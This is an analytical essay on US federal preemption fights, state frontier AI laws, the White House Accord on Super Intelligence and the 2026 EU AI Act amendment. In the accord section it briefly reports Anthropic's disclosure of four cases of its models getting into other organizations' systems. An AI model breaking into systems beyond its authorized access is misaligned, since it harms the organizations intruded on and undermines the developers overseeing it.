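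Revoking Biden's order didn't undo what agencies had already done under it. Three days later, Trump signed a replacement, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, that directed three of his advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action that had followed from Biden's order. The new order also called for an action plan.

The Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, followed in July 2025. It repealed no law and placed no duty on developers. Besides the review of Federal Trade Commission cases, it told agencies to consider a state's AI rules before funding AI projects there, and to limit the money if those rules would make the funding less effective. This gave states a reason to weaken their AI laws to keep their funding.

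It also recommended some new restrictions. One would require federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, which would make it harder to build a biological weapon with an AI model's help.

### Three attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House passed a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote it so that states that kept such laws would lose access to a federal broadband fund. Seventeen Republican governors objected, as did 40 state attorneys general from both parties. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz but then abandoned it and moved to strike the moratorium, which the Senate did on July 1 by 99 votes to 1.

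The opposition was less complete than that vote suggests, since Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once he had lost. Its supporters tried again that autumn to pass preemption, this time through the annual defense bill, but congressional leaders left it out in early December.

Trump signed his order against state AI laws days later. He set up the task force to sue states, and told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and withhold part of the remaining broadband money from states that had them. Five months earlier, the Senate had refused to write a similar threat into law.

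In March 2026 the administration proposed a national law to replace the state ones. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists the topics of its legislative framework as children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce. It does not list catastrophic risk from frontier models, the subject of the California and New York laws. A federal law that covered only the listed topics and overrode the state laws would relax the rules on frontier developers, even if it tightened the rules on products for children.

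Federal attempts to override state AI laws have so far achieved less than their supporters hoped. New York and Illinois both enacted frontier AI laws after Trump's December 2025 order.

### A promise in place of a rule

By September 2026 Anthropic alone had reported four cases of its models getting into other organizations' systems, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump responded to the industry's incidents with an agreement. On September 29 he and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for four layers of controls:

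1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and making sure that models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that someone acts on them.

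If the agreement were law, it would be stricter than California's SB 53 in at least one way, because SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. But the audit is a promise rather than a legal requirement. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The people involved disagreed about whether a law should follow. Amodei signed the accord but, according to Basu, told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", and Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing". The same day, Trump promised not to "stifle" AI and ordered federal agencies to call it "super intelligence".

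Five days later Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic. It coordinates federal work and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) quotes Trump's post saying that the task force will "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". He also said that it would protect the interests of all Americans and consult consumer and religious groups. Creating the task force changed no rules, but the choice of an intelligence chief to lead it suggests that Trump sees AI partly as a security problem.

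In the November speech rejecting robust regulation, he called AI "almost completely good" but conceded that it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, Business Standard reports. The evidence from that autumn suggests that he accepted AI was risky but still refused to require companies to address the risks.

### State laws and the bills that would replace them

Like California's SB 53, New York's law makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework, but it gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident, not 15 days. Illinois's law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. This is close to the third layer of the White House Accord, except that in Illinois the audits are required by law.

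Congress could still override all three state laws. Two proposals matter most, apart from the draft that Anthropic wrote.

In June 2026, two House members, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft proposal that would preempt state AI laws for three years. It would also write existing federal programs into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

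A time limit makes an override less damaging, because the states get their powers back unless Congress acts again. But three years is a long time in AI; GPT-4 was a few months old three years before the draft.

The second proposal, from the Senate, would restrict developers more. Cruz, the majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would create a "duty of care", requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the bill would apply only to the most advanced models and would override state AI laws. When Reuters first reported these terms on September 11, the senators had not published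 any text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

Cruz had promised in 2025 to beat China without "European-style regulations". A power to stop a model before release is stricter than anything the EU AI Act applies to ordinary chatbots, so his position had changed a good deal. He was responding at least partly to danger, since he wrote that he was working with the other two on biological and nuclear threats. The AI company leaders' September appeals can't have caused the change, because Amodei published his first essay the day after the Reuters report, but the leaders may have helped cause it earlier in the summer.

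Congress hasn't settled the details that would determine whether either bill relaxes the rules overall. The Senate version would replace a duty to publish a safety plan with what appears to be a much stricter duty to prevent disasters. But developers might have less to do than under the Illinois law if the government rarely used its power to block models.

Neither bill passed before the November elections. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, reported that more lawmakers were willing to regulate AI in September but had no quick way to do it. Some House Democrats asked the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that by late September only a "relatively toothless" measure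 on electricity costs had a plausible chance of passing.

### Voters and the next Congress

Polls give governments little reason to loosen AI rules for fear that voters will punish them for losing the race. In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. Among Republicans, 79 percent chose the rules. The survey's sponsor, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to help the United States compete with China, had no obvious interest in this result.

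People can prefer safety rules in a survey and still vote on other issues, as they mostly did in November 2026. The Democrats won both houses of Congress, but Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

When voters could decide directly, they were willing to slow the industry down, passing more than 30 ballot measures to restrict data centers. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data center capacity. A shortage of computing power could delay American developers far longer than a 30-day test would, though few people would call a zoning restriction an AI safety rule, and many voters were probably thinking of their electricity bills.

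The new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats are preparing a "flood" of bills on AI systems and data centers, after a Republican Congress declined to pass any restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). The bills will be hard to pass because Trump can still veto them, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*.

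On the morning after the election, Hashim reported that Democrats might end up with as many as 56 senators and 261 representatives. That would leave them 4 votes short of the 60 they usually need to end debate in the Senate. To override a veto, they would need 11 more senators and 29 more representatives, for totals of 67 and 290. A binding AI law therefore needs either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

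Democrats can take some actions without the president's support. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, lists investigations, negotiations over spending and blocking nominees. Democrats could also reject preemption, which would take only a majority. Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, expects more regulation from the states too, since Democrats won several races for governor.

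As of early December 2026, no federal law requires an American developer to test a frontier model before release or to tell anyone about an accident. California requires a published safety framework and incident reports, and New York and Illinois will impose their own requirements starting in January. Trump's order threatens these laws but has not removed them.

### What the EU postponed

The amendment to the AI Act became final in the summer of 2026. Parliament backed it on June 16, the Council of national governments followed on June 29, and it took effect on July 27. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains delays, exemptions and new restrictions:

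| Subject | Change | Form |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring | Start moved from August 2026 to December 2027 | Delay of 16 months |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | Start moved from August 2027 to August 2028 | Delay of 12 months |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Systems already on sale have until December 2026 | Delay of 4 months |
| AI in machinery | Most high-risk duties no longer apply directly | Exemption |
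| Companies of up to 750 people | Simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines | Exemption |
| Sexual images without consent, and child abuse material | Two new prohibitions from December 2026 | Tightening |
| Supervision of chatbots and large platforms | More power for the EU's AI Office | Tightening |
| General-purpose models | Duties in force since August 2025 remain | Almost none |

The first delay matters most, because it covers systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a university. Its effects will also last beyond December 2027, because a system already on the market when the rules begin has to comply only if its maker later significantly changes the design. The amendment confirms that this exception covers every unit of the same type and model.

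A company that sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. The delay has therefore given companies another 16 months to launch products that may never have to comply. But developers update most AI software often, so many of these products will probably lose their exemption before long.

On this point, the EU is stricter with public authorities than with companies. If a high-risk system is meant for use by public authorities, its provider and the authority using it must comply by August 2030, even if nobody has changed the design.

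The amendment extends relief for small firms to "small mid-caps", which can have almost 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is usually €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher, but small mid-caps now face whichever is lower. For one with €100 million in turnover, the maximum drops from €15 million to €3 million.

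Legislators also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. The definition no longer covers features that only assist the user or make a machine more efficient, unless their failure would endanger someone's health or safety. Most of the Act no longer applies to AI in machinery, but the European Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. If it does so on time, workers will lose little protection.

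One change doesn't fit neatly into any of the five forms of relaxation. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to "take measures to support" this knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. The duty remains, but a company could meet it by doing very little.

Parliament and the Council rejected some of the Commission's proposals. The Commission had wanted to let companies skip registering a system in a public database if they had decided for themselves that it wasn't high-risk. The legislators kept the registration duty but simplified it, according to the law firm Cooley. Without registration, outsiders would have had trouble finding out which companies had exempted themselves from the high-risk rules, much as researchers in New York City couldn't tell which employers the hiring law covered.

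### What the EU kept and added

The two new prohibitions took effect on December 2, 2026. One covers AI that produces realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell a system made for either purpose. It also may not sell a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the company has not added adequate safeguards. The prohibitions also apply to systems that were already on the market. These are ordinary protective rules, and they slow down some developers, who have to test and filter their products before selling them.

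The EU left the duties of general-purpose model developers almost unchanged. The amendment removes the Commission's power to approve the code of practice by a formal legal act, on the ground that such codes have limited legal effect. The Commission's power to fine developers that breach their duties took effect on schedule in August 2026. New chatbots must also tell people that they are talking to a machine.

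The amendment gives new powers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI. The office is now solely responsible for most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's own chatbot, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National regulators remain responsible for some fields, including policing and banking. The office can inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and seal its rooms. It can also make a company's promises binding and fine the company for breaking them.

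If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can charge it up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover takes in about €55 million a day, so it could owe up to €2.7 million a day. After about seven months, the total could exceed €600 million, the maximum fine for a company of that size that breaks the rules on general-purpose models.

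Whether the office will use these powers depends partly on money. The amendment requires the office to have "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's ordinary budget.

### Why they loosened the rules

US and EU officials cited competition, but they also had other reasons. Rivalry, lobbying, party ideology and unfinished standards would each lead to somewhat different decisions at different times, so it is possible to judge roughly which mattered most in each case.

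#### The repeal of Biden's order

Party ideology best explains the repeal of Biden's AI order. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised the repeal, saying that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. That passage doesn't mention China. Trump revoked the order, along with 77 other Biden orders and memoranda, a week before DeepSeek's success frightened American investors. The document revoking them opens with complaints about diversity programs, immigration and climate policy.

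The replacement order did make dominance in AI the goal, and the White House was still making a similar argument in June 2026. In the purpose clause of the testing order, it credited America's lead partly to Trump's refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Rivalry quickly became the official justification. But if Kamala Harris had won the election, the original order would probably have survived, and China would have been just as close behind.

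#### The campaign against state laws

Lobbying fits the timing of preemption better than ideology does. The House passed the moratorium on state AI laws two months after OpenAI and Google had asked for federal action against such laws. Ideology is also a poor explanation because Republicans have traditionally defended the states against Washington, and 17 Republican governors did so here.

The breadth of these measures also suggests that companies' costs were a motive. A government that only wanted to win the race could have overridden just the state laws on frontier models. The moratorium and the December order also covered laws on matters such as discrimination by hiring software. A company that sells software in 50 states would want those laws removed too, but they have almost no bearing on whether America or China builds the most capable AI.

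The argument about rivalry with China persuaded the president and a narrow majority in the House, but it didn't keep Republican senators behind the moratorium. They abandoned it over children's safety and the rights of their own states, which suggests that fear of China isn't strong enough to make governments relax their rules regardless of their other concerns.

#### The refusal to add rules in 2026

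The lobbying explanation is weaker after September 2026, because Trump offered only a voluntary accord even though the largest developers had endorsed a slower pace. But the industry was divided, and some investors and smaller companies may have kept asking for light regulation. The remaining explanations are Trump's own dislike of regulation and his wish to stay ahead, and he usually expresses both in his statements.

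California, New York and Illinois, all governed by Democrats, tightened their AI rules even though they face the same Chinese competition as the rest of the country. This is partial evidence that party matters more than rivalry with China. But states aren't responsible for national defense, so their governors can worry less about China than a president does. Democratic governors also softened the rules, as Gavin Newsom did when he vetoed California's SB 1047.

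A better test begins in January, when control of Congress will change while the rivalry with China stays about the same. If Democrats pass binding rules for frontier developers, party control probably held the last Congress back. If they hesitate and cite China, rivalry will be a stronger explanation. Because Trump can veto whatever they pass, their votes will be better evidence than the number of new laws.

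#### The European delay

The EU explained the delay in the amendment's 47 recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the legal text. It blamed missing technical standards and member states that were slow to set up their regulators. Without the standards, a company that wanted to comply would not have known exactly how. The recitals mention competitiveness and innovation but never China or the United States.

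Companies had also been asking for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, called for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission publicly refused. By the time it proposed a delay that November, the standards bodies had missed a second deadline. The firms got 16 more months to comply with the high-risk rules for listed areas, but no pause on the rules for general-purpose models, which didn't depend on the missing standards. If lobbying or fear of losing the AI race had been the main cause of the delay, Mistral's request for a pause on the rules for its own models should have been among the first Brussels granted.

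Missing standards only partly explain the EU's changes. The Commission proposed letting the high-risk rules start before December 2027 if the standards were ready. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates for legal certainty, so companies will get the full delay even if the standards arrive early. Missing standards also don't explain why the EU lowered the maximum fines for mid-sized companies and redefined "safety component". Those changes respond to complaints from European industry about paperwork and overlapping laws.

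This is economic rivalry, but much milder than the race for AI supremacy. European officials were worried about costs to ordinary manufacturers and software firms, and some critics think they did too little even to reduce those. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only gave Brussels more time. The rules for high-risk systems are still in the Act, and most of them will apply in full if the EU does nothing more. If the standards are ready by December 2027, the EU will no longer be able to cite their absence as a reason to postpone the rules again.
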